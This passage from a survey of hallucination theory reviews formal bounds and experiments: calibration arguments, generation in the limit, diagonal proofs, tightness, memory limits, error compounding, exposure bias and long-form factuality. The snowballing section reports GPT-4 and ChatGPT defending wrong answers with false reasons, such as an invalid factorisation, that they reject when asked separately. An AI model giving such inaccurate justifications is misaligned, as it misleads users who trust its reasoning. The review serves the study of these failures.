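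They also bound how much of the innovation is false. For the same numbers, with probability at least 95%, false statements receive at least 98% of the probability that the model places outside its data. The argument uses calibration only in the previous step, to show that the model has to innovate, because a calibrated model must give some probability to every true statement, including those missing from the data.

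More data alone would not help. This was less clear from Kalai and Vempala's work, where one version of the bound had an error term that grew with the size of the training set. With 1,000 truths and a million unseen statements, that version became trivial once the training set passed about 1,000 examples, and they needed a further assumption to fix this. Das and Srivastava don't need that assumption, but their floor is smaller by a factor of $K + 1$ when they translate their result back into missing mass. Their bound is therefore strong if we can measure a model's innovation rate, but very weak if we know only the missing mass.

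The result depends mainly on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This assumption excludes patterns, so the result does not cover a model that has learned to add and gives the right answer to a new sum. The framework also has no notion of truth apart from the source, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement that Wikipedia lacks, even if the statement was true. Real models write new sentences in almost every answer, and many of them are correct, so a high innovation rate in this sense does not imply a high rate of falsehood.

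Das and Srivastava tested the idea on models trained on 2,350 customer reviews to predict each word from the previous one to six words. A human judge and four language models decided whether each generated text could be a review. For every judge, the hallucination rate rose and fell closely with the innovation rate. The test violated the theorem's assumptions, so the result is some evidence that the relation is robust. But texts that couldn't be reviews are usually garbled, which is a different failure from stating a plausible falsehood.

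### Breadth against validity

Avoiding hallucination by reciting the training data is one example of a wider trade-off between producing only valid texts and producing the full range of them. A separate line of theory studies this trade-off without probabilities. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) describe a game in which an adversary picks a language (a set of strings) from a possibly infinite list of candidates and reveals its strings one by one. After each string, an algorithm has to output a new string from the same language, without being told whether it succeeded.

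They proved that for every countable list there is an algorithm that eventually stops making mistakes. This surprised researchers, because E. Mark Gold had shown in 1967 that no algorithm can, in general, work out which language the adversary picked. Taken alone, the result means that correct examples are enough for an algorithm to eventually avoid hallucinating.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm avoids invalid strings by giving up variety. Suppose the candidate languages are "all strings" and "all strings of even length", and every example so far has even length. An algorithm that outputs only even-length strings is safe either way, but if the language is "all strings", it misses every string of odd length. With only these two candidates, the first odd-length example would show which is correct. With infinitely many, the algorithm may have to keep narrowing its output forever. Kleinberg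 and Mullainathan observed that theirs hallucinates early on, when its guess at the language is still too broad, and later confines itself to an ever smaller part of the language, a problem known in machine learning as mode collapse. They left open whether a better algorithm could avoid both problems.

For most lists of candidate languages, no generator can, given enough examples, cover every unseen string of the language and nothing else. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) shows that such a generator would let an observer identify the language, which Gold's result rules out. The proof requires a way to check whether the generator can output a given string. Any system that writes one token at a time allows this check, including a language model that calls a code interpreter. Later work removed this requirement.

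How much breadth a valid generator must give up depends on the definition of breadth. Kalavasis and colleagues found that a large class of generators fails even when they may leave out any finite number of strings, and *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) confirms the tension for every formal notion of breadth proposed up to then. But *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) requires only that a generator cover some positive fraction of the language, and shows that an algorithm can do this while remaining valid. The trade-off is therefore much milder for a generator that may leave out a fixed share of what is true. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) focuses on how broadly an algorithm can generate while remaining valid in the long run. According to *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, for each combination of breadth and hallucination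 rate there is a list of languages that allows exactly that combination and nothing stricter. It remains open when allowing a higher hallucination rate makes more breadth possible.

None of these theorems involves likelihood directly, but they bear on it because the likelihood objective penalises the two failures very differently. Maximising likelihood amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the training distribution to the model, and Kalavasis and colleagues point out that this divergence becomes infinite as soon as the model gives zero probability to one valid text. The penalty for hallucination is much smaller. If a perfect predictor moved a fifth of its probability onto falsehoods and shrank everything else in proportion, its loss would rise by only $-\ln 0.8$, or about 0.22 per text. When a learner can't achieve both breadth and validity, the objective therefore favours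 breadth. This supports the likelihood premise without relying on singletons or arbitrary facts.

Kalavasis and colleagues also show that the conflict disappears if the learner sees strings marked as *not* belonging to the language. Validity and full breadth are then both possible for every countable list of languages. A training corpus contains no such marks, but post-training can supply them when people reject bad answers. The theorem gives a reason to expect this feedback to help more than further pretraining on correct text.

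### Released models and other architectures

Under the heading "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", the preprint by Kalai and colleagues describes a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. Theorem 1 allows such a system but implies that its $\delta$ must be large. For a model that abstains on everything, $\delta$ is close to one unless the training text also consists largely of abstentions.

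The theorem implies that developers must choose between matching the training distribution and avoiding errors on facts they can't teach the model. Pretraining favours matching the distribution, but post-training can reverse that preference. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a well-aligned model *should* be poorly calibrated in their sense. GPT-4's loss of calibration after reinforcement learning fits this only loosely, because OpenAI measured it on multiple-choice questions and the theorem concerns freely generated text. The theorem doesn't explain why assistants still guess after post-training, which needs a different explanation, such as rewards for guessing.

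The proof therefore shows that likelihood training contributes to hallucination in base models, and contributes a lot where many facts are arbitrary and rare. It doesn't make likelihood training a necessary cause. The preprint lists other sources of error that exist under any objective. One is false statements in the training data. Another is computational hardness, since no model can be expected to decrypt a securely encrypted message, however it is trained. A third is an unfamiliar question that resembles a familiar one, such as whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead.

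The proofs give less support to the premise about architecture. In Theorems 1 to 3, $\hat p$ can be any probability distribution over texts, and the preprint states that the analysis relies on neither next-word prediction nor transformers. A recurrent network with the same data and the same $\delta$ has the same lower bound on its error rate. By the chain rule, generating text one token at a time makes no statistical difference either. Kalai and Vempala allow one exception, which is that a transformer can do only a limited amount of computation per token, so it may start a sentence that it can't finish truthfully. This problem comes from limited computation, not from the statistics of the objective.

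Architecture does enter through Theorem 4, which covers questions with exactly one correct answer among at least $C$ options and no chance to abstain:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\text{opt}(\mathcal{G})$$

Here $\text{opt}(\mathcal{G})$ is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of a given design can reach, whatever its parameter values. If the design can't represent the difference between right and wrong answers, as with a trigram model that predicts each word from only the previous two, this rate is high and so is the error rate. The formula doesn't contain $\delta$, so this floor on the error rate holds whether or not the model is calibrated, and changing the objective can't lower it.

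The authors put DeepSeek-V3's miscounting of letters in this category. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, spells the word out letter by letter and reliably gets such counts right. Both models are transformers, so even here the architecture itself wasn't at fault. A better design or more steps of working can remove errors of this kind, but neither can supply a birthday that appears nowhere in the data.

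## Proofs about unbounded inputs and infinite sequences

The best-known theoretical argument for the missing-bound premise doesn't involve likelihood. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a computable function, which here means a program that accepts any text and always returns an answer. Truth is another function, $f$, which gives each input exactly one correct answer. Inputs are finite strings of any length, so there are infinitely many of them. The model trains on a stream of inputs paired with correct answers and passes through a series of states, one after each example. The paper defines the model as hallucinating if every one of these states answers at least one input wrongly. To avoid hallucinating, the model must therefore answer every input correctly after some finite number of examples.

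### The diagonal argument

The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Put the models in a list, one per row, with a separate row for each state of each model. Give each input a column. Then define the truth so that it disagrees with the first row on the first input, with the second row on the second input, and so on down the diagonal. For yes-or-no questions, the corner of the table might look like this:

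| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes | no |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 4 | no | yes | no | **no** |
| Truth | no | yes | no | yes |

Model 4 is right about the first three inputs and wrong about the fourth. Every other model on the list also gives at least one wrong answer, however long the list is. More training doesn't help. If the examples arrive in column order, Xu et al.'s numbering always pairs a state with a test input it has not yet trained on.

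A second construction produces more errors, making each model wrong on infinitely many inputs. When answers can be any text, the correct answer to the nth input can be chosen to differ from the answers of the first n models in the list. The tenth model is then wrong on the tenth input and on every later one.

The list can contain any collection of models that a program could write out one after another. One such collection is all programs that run in polynomial time, meaning their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. According to Xu and colleagues, this collection includes all current language models. If the truth must also be computable, the list cannot contain every computable model, because it would then include a program that computes the truth and makes no mistakes. Xu and colleagues therefore construct a separate truth function for each computable model.

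The theorem explicitly makes no assumptions about the training objective, the architecture or the method of picking tokens. It would also hold for a model somehow trained to maximise truth, so it does not support the premise that transformers hallucinate because they optimise likelihood.

The proof does depend on the inputs being unbounded. If there were only two yes-or-no questions, there would be four possible sets of answers. A list of four models could include all four sets, so one model would be right whatever the true answers were. The same holds for any finite number of questions. A program that stores every training example would then make no errors once it had stored the answer to every question.

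The main weakness of the argument is that the truth function is defined only to contradict the models. There's no reason to think that birthdays or chemical formulas follow such a pattern. Some tasks are also easy despite having infinitely many possible inputs. For example, a short program can add whole numbers of any length without error, given enough time and storage.

Xu and his co-authors try to close this gap with tasks that take too long to compute. One is to list all strings of $n$ characters in a two-letter alphabet. There are about a million strings of 20 characters and about $10^{15}$ of 50, so no polynomial-time model can list them all once $n$ is large enough. But a model fails at this task by stopping early or running out of time, which has little in common with inventing an expansion of "PGGB". They acknowledge that their result doesn't account for hallucinations on problems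 within a model's computing power. The result also doesn't apply to a model that never answers, or to one that gets information about the truth from a source other than its training examples, such as a database.

Mohsin and colleagues include the halting problem, whose correct answers are not defined in terms of the models. The problem is to determine whether a program will eventually stop on a particular input, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly every time. Any model that always answers yes or no must therefore be wrong in infinitely many cases. If it were wrong in only finitely many, a programmer could solve the halting problem by storing the correct answers to those cases in a table and using the model for the rest.

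Programmers ask whether a loop will terminate, so this example is closer to ordinary use. But the proof allows only two answers. A model that can also say "I can't tell" can avoid every error and still be useful on programs whose behaviour is easy to work out. The proof also requires infinitely many programs. For all programs up to a given length, there is a finite table of correct answers, even though no general method can fill it in.

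Mohsin and his co-authors also restate the diagonal theorems, but they make a slip in one proof. To show that every model errs infinitely often, they use the formula $k \bmod (k+1)$ to choose which model to contradict on input $k$. This formula always equals $k$, so the construction guarantees only one error per model. The claim is still correct, because Xu and his co-authors prove it with their second construction.

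### How often a user would meet an error

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument but deny that it explains any practical problem. They strengthen the argument by allowing a truth that no program can compute, so that every computable model gets the same truth wrong on infinitely many inputs. Then they give each input a probability and ask how likely a model is to answer a randomly drawn input wrongly.

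An infinite set of errors can have a very small probability. Suppose the inputs are numbered from zero and input $i$ has probability $(1/2)^{i+1}$. A model that is right on the first 20 inputs and wrong on all the rest makes infinitely many errors, but its chance of error on a random input is $(1/2)^{20}$, about one in a million.

They prove that enough training data can push the chance of error below any level above zero, for every truth function and every distribution of inputs. The proof assumes that the training inputs come from the same distribution as the users' inputs and that every training answer is acceptable. It uses a program called Rote Memorizer, which stores all its training examples, returns the stored answer when an input matches one of them, and otherwise returns an empty string. As the data grow, the stored inputs cover nearly everything users are likely to ask. The formal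 definition counts an empty string as an error, but most people would call it an abstention, and by that standard Rote Memorizer never hallucinates.

The amount of data Rote Memorizer needs grows exponentially with the length of the inputs. If the alphabet has 27 characters and 99.5% of inputs have at most ten characters, the formula gives about $4.5 \times 10^{19}$ examples to bring the chance of error below 1%, with 99% confidence. That is about three million times the number of tokens in a pretraining set of 15 trillion. Suzuki and colleagues don't present this as a forecast for real models, since Rote Memorizer doesn't use patterns in language. But they do show that without such patterns an exponential amount of data is unavoidable.

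One of their theorems seems to favour the missing-bound premise, but its proof uses only a finite set of inputs. The theorem implies that without some knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be, nobody can determine in advance how much data will suffice. For any learning method and any number of examples $m$, some truth function and input distribution make the average chance of error at least one half. The proof takes a finite set of more than $2m$ equally likely inputs, so the examples leave over half of them unseen. Having infinitely many possible inputs guarantees that such a set exists for every $m$, but for a given $m$ it is enough to have more than $2m$.

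Suzuki et al. conclude that when hallucination is a practical problem, it is caused by the data or the algorithm, including limits on computation. This is a convincing reply to the diagonal argument, but it gives developers little reassurance, because they can't collect "enough data" in this sense and their users' questions don't all come from the training distribution.

### The open-world argument

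In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu (2025) rejects the condition that the data in training and in use come from the same distribution. Xu argues that an intelligent system has to work in unbounded space and time and on tasks its builders did not specify, so past regularities may fail. Xu's example is Bertrand Russell's turkey, which is fed at the same hour every day and keeps expecting this until the day it is slaughtered.

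Bowen Xu distinguishes errors of memory from errors of generalisation. Further training can correct a model that contradicts a fact in its training data. But if the data allow several generalisations and the model has learned one that turns out to be false, no amount of past data could have guaranteed the right choice. A second model that checks the first for errors has the same problem, since it too must generalise to new cases.

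Bowen Xu argues that abstention doesn't solve the problem either. A system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that $x \times 2 = x + x$ should be able to work out 1 × 2, rather than decline because the answer isn't in its records. This is a good objection to a system that abstains on everything new, but a weaker one to a system that works out products and declines to guess birthdays. The latter would still have to judge correctly which questions it can answer from its data.

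"Unbounded" here refers to the range of questions and to the future. Bowen Xu objects to the diagonal argument because real inputs and outputs have limited length, so the number of possible examples is finite. With enough resources, a training set could in theory contain them all.

The open-world argument shows that no learner, including a person, can be guaranteed to be correct, but it gives no error rate. It also doesn't seem to require an unbounded world. A single question is enough if the training data don't determine its answer and the system answers anyway. The invented town has only 1,000 people, but a system that guesses the 200 missing birthdays still has no guarantee of being correct.

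### Texts that never end

A model's output could also be unbounded. At every step the probabilities for the next token add up to one, but the probabilities of all finite texts may add up to less than one. The remaining probability belongs to texts that never end. Researchers call a model tight if it stops with probability one.

Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, give an example with an alphabet of two letters. Every text starts with *a*. After an *a*, the model writes another *a* with probability 0.7, writes *b* with probability 0.2 and stops with probability 0.1. After a *b* it always writes another *b*. The only texts that end are strings of *a*, and their total probability is

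$$\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} 0.7^{n} \times 0.1 = \frac{0.1}{1-0.7} = \frac{1}{3}$$

With probability two thirds, the model reaches a *b* and goes on forever.

A positive chance of stopping at every step doesn't prevent this. In another of their examples the chance at step $t$ is $1/(e^t+1)$, which shrinks so quickly that the model runs on forever about 30% of the time. If the chance at step $t$ is $1/(t+1)$ instead, the probability of still running after $n$ steps is

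$$\frac12 \times \frac23 \times \cdots \times \frac{n}{n+1} = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

This falls to zero, so the model is tight. In general, a model that is never certain to stop at a particular step is tight exactly when its chances of stopping at each step add up to infinity.

Du and colleagues proved that every transformer with a fixed number of layers and an ordinary softmax output is tight. The vectors inside such a network stay bounded however long the text gets, so the scores computed from them are bounded too, and softmax always gives the end marker at least some fixed probability $\xi > 0$. The chance that the text has not ended after $t$ tokens is then at most $(1-\xi)^t$. With $\xi = 0.001$, that is less than one in 20,000 after 10,000 tokens. In a real model $\xi$ could be far smaller, so the theorem puts no useful limit on length.

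Some recurrent networks are not tight, because their internal values can grow with the length of the text. Transformers have an advantage here. Likelihood training can also help. Du et al. show that n-gram models fitted by maximum likelihood are always tight. Every training text ends, so such a model has a route to the end marker from any point it can reach.

Whether a text ends also depends on the procedure that picks the tokens. Suppose a model always gives *a* a probability of 0.6 and the end marker 0.4. Random draws soon end the text, but greedy decoding picks *a* every time and never stops, even though the endless string has probability zero under the model. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) proved that this can happen with any procedure that never picks the least probable token, including sampling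 from only the $k$ most probable tokens.

Models also fail to end their text in practice. Welleck and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2, an early transformer from OpenAI, on Wikipedia and had it continue passages by greedy decoding. About 38% of the continuations reached the limit of 500 tokens without ending. They then changed the output layer so that the probability of the end marker could only rise as the continuation grew longer, and every continuation ended. However, the model's predictions got worse, with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, rising from 20.9 to 27.3. They suspect that likelihood training contributes to the failure to end, because it never runs the procedure that picks the tokens.

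Failing to stop is a different fault from writing something false. A program that counts upwards forever never writes anything false. Welleck and his co-authors print a continuation from a recurrent network with the modified output layer that is false but does end. It describes Du Fu, an eighth-century Chinese poet, as a member of the Order of the British Empire, and repeats itself many times before ending.

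### Errors in a bounded world

Kalai and colleagues proved a lower bound on errors that does not depend on infinite sets or sequences. They assume a finite set of texts for simplicity, and the bound applies even to the invented town.

Limited memory also causes errors in a finite world, which Mohsin and his co-authors prove by counting. A million yes-or-no facts with no pattern to them have $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible sets of answers, but a model with 900,000 bits of memory can represent at most $2^{900{,}000}$ of them. The model must therefore get at least one fact wrong for almost every possible set of correct answers.

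They also argue that the number of examples needed to learn $m$ such facts to within an error of $\epsilon$ grows with $m/\epsilon^2$. This looks too pessimistic for error-free data. If every fact is equally likely to appear, about 18 million random examples will contain all million facts with 99% probability, and a memoriser with enough capacity will then make no errors.

A counting argument shows that a model with too little memory must make errors, but not which kind. It could forget some facts and express doubt about them. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, explain why confident falsehoods use memory more efficiently. They consider a finite set of plausible statements, of which a few, chosen at random, are facts. The model gives each statement a confidence $\hat x$ between 0 and 1. They assume a closed world, where every statement outside the list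 of facts counts as false, so the model never has to guess about truths it hasn't seen.

The loss is $-\ln \hat x$ on a fact and $-\ln(1-\hat x)$ on a non-fact. Let $\varepsilon_K$ and $\varepsilon_N$ be the average losses that the model may have on each. When facts are very sparse, the solution that uses the least memory gives every fact the same confidence $x^*$. It gives exactly that confidence to a share $q^*$ of the non-facts as well, and zero to all the others:

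$$x^* = e^{-\varepsilon_K}, \qquad q^* = \frac{\varepsilon_N}{-\ln(1-x^*)}, \qquad \text{memory per fact} = \log_2\frac{1}{q^*}\ \text{bits}$$

With $\varepsilon_K = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon_N = 0.001$, every fact and roughly one in 2,350 non-facts get a confidence of about 90%. This requires about 11 bits of memory per fact. No confidence threshold can separate these non-facts from the facts, because their scores are identical.

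A short description that covers all the facts will also cover some other statements by accident. Similarly, a guard who remembers only the last three digits of a stolen card number will always catch the stolen card, but also stop one in a thousand other cards.

For 10,000 facts, each a 13-digit number, stored at 10 bits per fact, the formula implies that about 10 billion false numbers receive, by accident, the same confidence as the true ones. An exact list would remove every error and need about 31 bits per fact. Eliminating all errors therefore takes only finite memory when the number of possible statements is finite. The formula for the best solution describes the limit in which the ratio of statements to facts grows without bound, and in that limit eliminating all errors would take infinitely many bits per fact. Guo and Li also prove a lower bound on the memory needed for any given error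 level, and this bound holds at finite sizes.

To test the theory, researchers trained small two-layer transformers to distinguish 15,145 random strings of 15 letters from all other such strings. The models assigned some strings outside the list as much confidence as those on it. In a model with one parameter per string, the scores carried about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the same losses. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model, on 10,000 identification numbers or book numbers, and the excess was 14–22%. Every string within a task had the same length, so varying length can't explain the errors. However, the models scored strings instead of generating text, and they were trained on labelled non-facts, which ordinary pretraining doesn't provide.

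The trigram model needs an even smaller world, with just the two sentences that begin "She lost it" and "He lost it", each occurring half the time. When it has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", it has only "out of" to go on. Let $a$ be its probability for "her" at that point and $b$ its probability for "his". They can add up to at most one, so the error rate is

$$\text{err} = \tfrac12(1-a) + \tfrac12(1-b) = 1 - \frac{a+b}{2} \;\ge\; \frac12$$

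Likelihood training gives each of the two words a probability of one half, so the model is wrong half the time. Any other split, including always choosing "her", gives the same error rate.

The bound on context causes this error. The word that determines the correct completion, "She" or "He", is eight places back, so a model that could use eight words of context instead of two could complete both sentences correctly.

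### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Unboundedness is neither necessary nor sufficient for hallucination. The trigram model errs in a world of only two sentences, while the addition program handles infinitely many inputs without error, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm eventually stops making mistakes on infinite languages.

Infinity is essential only to the stronger claim that some errors would remain however much data, memory and computing time a model had. If the number of possible inputs were finite, a complete table of answers would remove those errors, but nobody can build such a table for open-ended questions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible strings of ten tokens, and a training set of 15 trillion tokens can cover hardly any of them. For a real model, it makes no practical difference whether the number of possible inputs is infinite or merely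 that large.

Length could still contribute to hallucination if the error rate rises as inputs or answers get longer. None of these theorems establishes whether this happens in trained transformers, so it has to be measured.

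## Experiments on the length of the answer

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, gave the best-known argument that errors grow because a model keeps writing. Suppose each new token has a probability $e$ of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With $e = 0.001$, the chance of a correct answer is 37% at 1,000 tokens and 0.7% at 5,000. Training can make $e$ smaller, but unless it reaches zero, a long enough answer will almost certainly go wrong. LeCun therefore calls models that write one token at a time "doomed".

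The formula gives the probability that a whole answer contains no errors, which falls with length even if the error rate per claim stays constant. LeCun's argument is more pessimistic because it assumes that a text that has left the set of correct answers never returns. On that assumption, 63% of answers would have left the set by token 1,000, and more than 99% by token 5,000. Claims late in a long answer should then be much less reliable than early ones, which experiments can test.

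### Assumptions and replies

LeCun's slides explicitly state one assumption, "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies two more: $e$ is the same at every position, and no error is recoverable. Miranda instead models a text as moving between two states, on course and off course. If it goes off course with probability $e$ per token and returns with probability $r$, the share of text that is off course settles at $e/(e+r)$. With $e = 0.001$ and $r = 0.01$, that is 9%, however long the answer. The chance of a flawless 1,000-token answer is still 37%, but most of the text is right. Miranda proposes testing which of the two models fits systems that have a program to check their output, but reports no results.

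*Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a LessWrong post, reproduces a defence of LeCun by the user Razied. Razied says that a model learns from text written by people but then has to continue its own text, which is slightly different, and that every new token takes it further from its training data. In Razied's example of chess commentary, ChatGPT writes that the queen was captured when it wasn't, a mistake chess books don't make, and bases its next moves on that mistake. Razied argues that fixing this would require a collection of model errors and corrections many times larger than the internet.

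One reply in the discussion is that a model reasoning in writing can correct a wrong answer. In that case the probability of error rises and then falls, which LeCun's formula doesn't allow.

Razied answers with a version that doesn't use the formula. Let $p$ be the distribution of human text and $q$ that of the model. The average log-probability under $p$ of a text of $n$ tokens from the model is

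$$-n\left(D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) + H(q)\right)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence per token and $H(q)$ the model's entropy per token. For human text it is $-nH(p)$. Razied claims that the first is always lower, so model text becomes exponentially less probable than human text as it gets longer.

This claim doesn't always hold. If people write one word 70% of the time and another 30%, a model that always writes the first has an average log-probability of −0.36 per word, against −0.61 for people, so its text is more probable than theirs. Even where the claim does hold, improbable text need not be false. The post's author makes a related point, that the model only needs to make sensible next steps, not reproduce a typical human text. Razied later repeated the chess test with GPT-4, which played legal moves until it lost track of the board about 30 moves into the game.

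Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the assumption that every token is critical. They cite a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens in natural text depended noticeably on distant context. They call such tokens key tokens, along with others that carry facts or logic, and give them a separate error rate:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

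Here $k$ is the number of key tokens. The result depends on how $k$ grows with the length of the text. Suppose a key token goes wrong 1% of the time and other tokens never do:

| Number of key tokens | Flawless at 1,000 tokens | Flawless at 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 9% of all tokens | 40% | 1% |
| Square root of the length | 72% | 49% |
| Fixed at 50 | 61% | 61% |

The first row gives almost the same results as LeCun's formula with an error rate of 0.0009 per token, which is the average when 9% of the tokens have a 1% error rate. Concentrating errors in a few tokens is therefore not enough to improve much on his estimate. The gentler rows also require key tokens to become rarer as the text gets longer, which Arbuzov and colleagues treat as a hypothesis. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured $k$ and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

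*HalluGuard* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a more recent theoretical paper, also includes exponential growth in its upper bound on the risk of hallucination. One term of the bound is proportional to $e^{\beta T} - 1$, where $T$ is the length of the output and $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms. But the real risk can be far below the bound, and $\beta$ may be zero, in which case the term disappears.

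### Exposure bias and the theory of imitation

Razied's defence is a form of the exposure-bias argument, that a model trained on correct prefixes is unprepared for its own mistakes. The theory comes from imitation learning, where a system copies an expert from recordings. A car that learns to steer from recordings of good drivers may drift towards the edge of the road, into a position the recordings never showed.

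In the classic worst case, one mistake spoils every later step. If the learner makes a first mistake with probability 0.0001 per step, an average of about 0.5 steps are spoiled in a run of 100 and about 48 in a run of 1,000. A run ten times as long has nearly a hundred times as many spoiled steps because a mistake is more likely and, on average, more steps follow it.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the logarithmic loss, the one language models use, can avoid this. Since the token losses add up to the loss of the whole text, training fits the distribution of whole texts and not just single steps. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, state the result for language models. Let $\Pi$ be the set of models that training can choose from, and suppose it contains the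 true distribution. With $N$ training texts and probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D_H^2 \le \frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

where $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance between the model's texts and the true ones. On any score between 0 and 1, the model falls short of its source by at most $D_H$. The length of the text doesn't appear.

With toy numbers of a million candidate models, 100,000 texts and 99% confidence, $D_H$ is at most 0.019. If a text scores 1 when it contains no falsehoods and 0 otherwise, the model's share of flawless texts is at most two percentage points below its source's, whether the texts have ten tokens or ten thousand. This requires the error per token to fall as texts get longer, whereas LeCun's formula keeps it fixed.

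Foster and colleagues also trained imitators on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the imitators' shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. Simplified language-generation tests with transformers gave a similar but less clear result.

The guarantee fails if no model in the set matches the true distribution, and no real network matches all the text on the internet exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues constructed cases in which the best available model has a squared distance of $\varepsilon^2$, but likelihood training picks one whose squared distance grows in proportion to $\varepsilon^2 H$ for texts of $H$ tokens, until it reaches a ceiling. At 1,000 tokens, a best possible value of 0.0001 could become a value on the order of 0.1. They proved that every objective that sums losses token by token has this weakness in the worst case. Another method avoids it but requires an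 impractical amount of computation.

This is the formal result closest to the combined claim, because the objective, the length and the limits of the network all contribute. But it applies to any network that can't represent its data, and it measures the overall difference between the model's distribution of text and its source's, which can include differences in style as well as in truth.

### When training on correct prefixes fails

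Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, show that training may fail to produce an accurate next-token predictor. They think this is a deeper problem, which the argument about compounding errors overlooks. That argument assumes an accurate predictor that makes occasional mistakes, which a program could repair by checking the text and backtracking.

Their task is to find a path in a star-shaped graph, with several arms leading out from a start node. The model receives the connections, the start and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write out the path. When it predicts each node during training, it is given the correct path so far. Once it has the first node of the correct arm, it can find every later node by looking up what the previous one connects to. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do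 arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer.

The shortcut doesn't work for the first node, which depends on the goal. Because the shortcut already predicts the rest of the path, training provides too little signal for the model to learn that one difficult choice. A model guessing among five arms would pick the right one a fifth of the time, and otherwise write out a wrong path without making another mistake. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes this as a way exposure bias can arise, since the first mistake can lead to a series of others.

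Both a transformer and Mamba, a state-space model, failed on new problems of the same kind as those in training. Bachmann and Nagarajan had some success with "teacherless" training, in which the model predicts several tokens ahead without being given the correct ones in between. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that this did not work consistently. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports that models solved the task reliably when their training objective required them to look both far ahead and back along the sequence.

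This result is good evidence against next-token training on tasks that need planning. It gives little support for length as the cause of the failure, because the decisive error is in the first token of the answer and the path can be short. Missing knowledge is not the cause, since the prompt contains the whole graph.

### Snowballing

A wrong first token can also lead a model into false statements of fact. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. Each set covered one problem: whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, or whether a list of 12 flights connected two cities. They expected the models to be unable to work out the answers in one step, because a transformer does a limited amount of computation per token. Yet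 GPT-4 began its answer with "yes" or "no" 96% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 98% of the time.

The models often answered incorrectly and then gave false reasons for their answers. Average accuracy was 17% for GPT-4 and 40% for ChatGPT. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but that product is 9685. When Zhang and colleagues showed each model its own false reasons in a new session, GPT-4 rejected 87% of them and ChatGPT rejected 67%. Zhang and colleagues call a false claim that the model rejects when asked separately a snowballed hallucination. They suggest that these hallucinations occur because training rewards continuations that are consistent with the text so far.

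The questions make this effect as visible as possible. Every number in the first set was prime, so a model that answered wrongly could only justify its answer with a false factorisation. The correct reply to a check such as "Is 10733 divisible by 3?" was therefore always no, and a model biased towards answering no would do well on these checks. Still, the experiment shows that a model can state a falsehood that it would reject in a separate conversation, so missing knowledge can't explain every hallucination.

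Asking the models to think step by step eliminated errors on the senator questions and cut the error rate to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. The improved answers were longer than the originals. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors contained a snowballed claim, because a mistake in one step carried over into the next.

### Where errors fall in long answers

Snowballing needs only a sentence or two, but *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested answers hundreds of words long. The researchers asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people, varying only the requested length. Their program split each answer into single facts and checked them against Wikipedia and then Google. Its results matched those of human checkers 89% of the time. The share of supported facts fell from 94.5% in answers of 100 words to 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5%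 at 500. In descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

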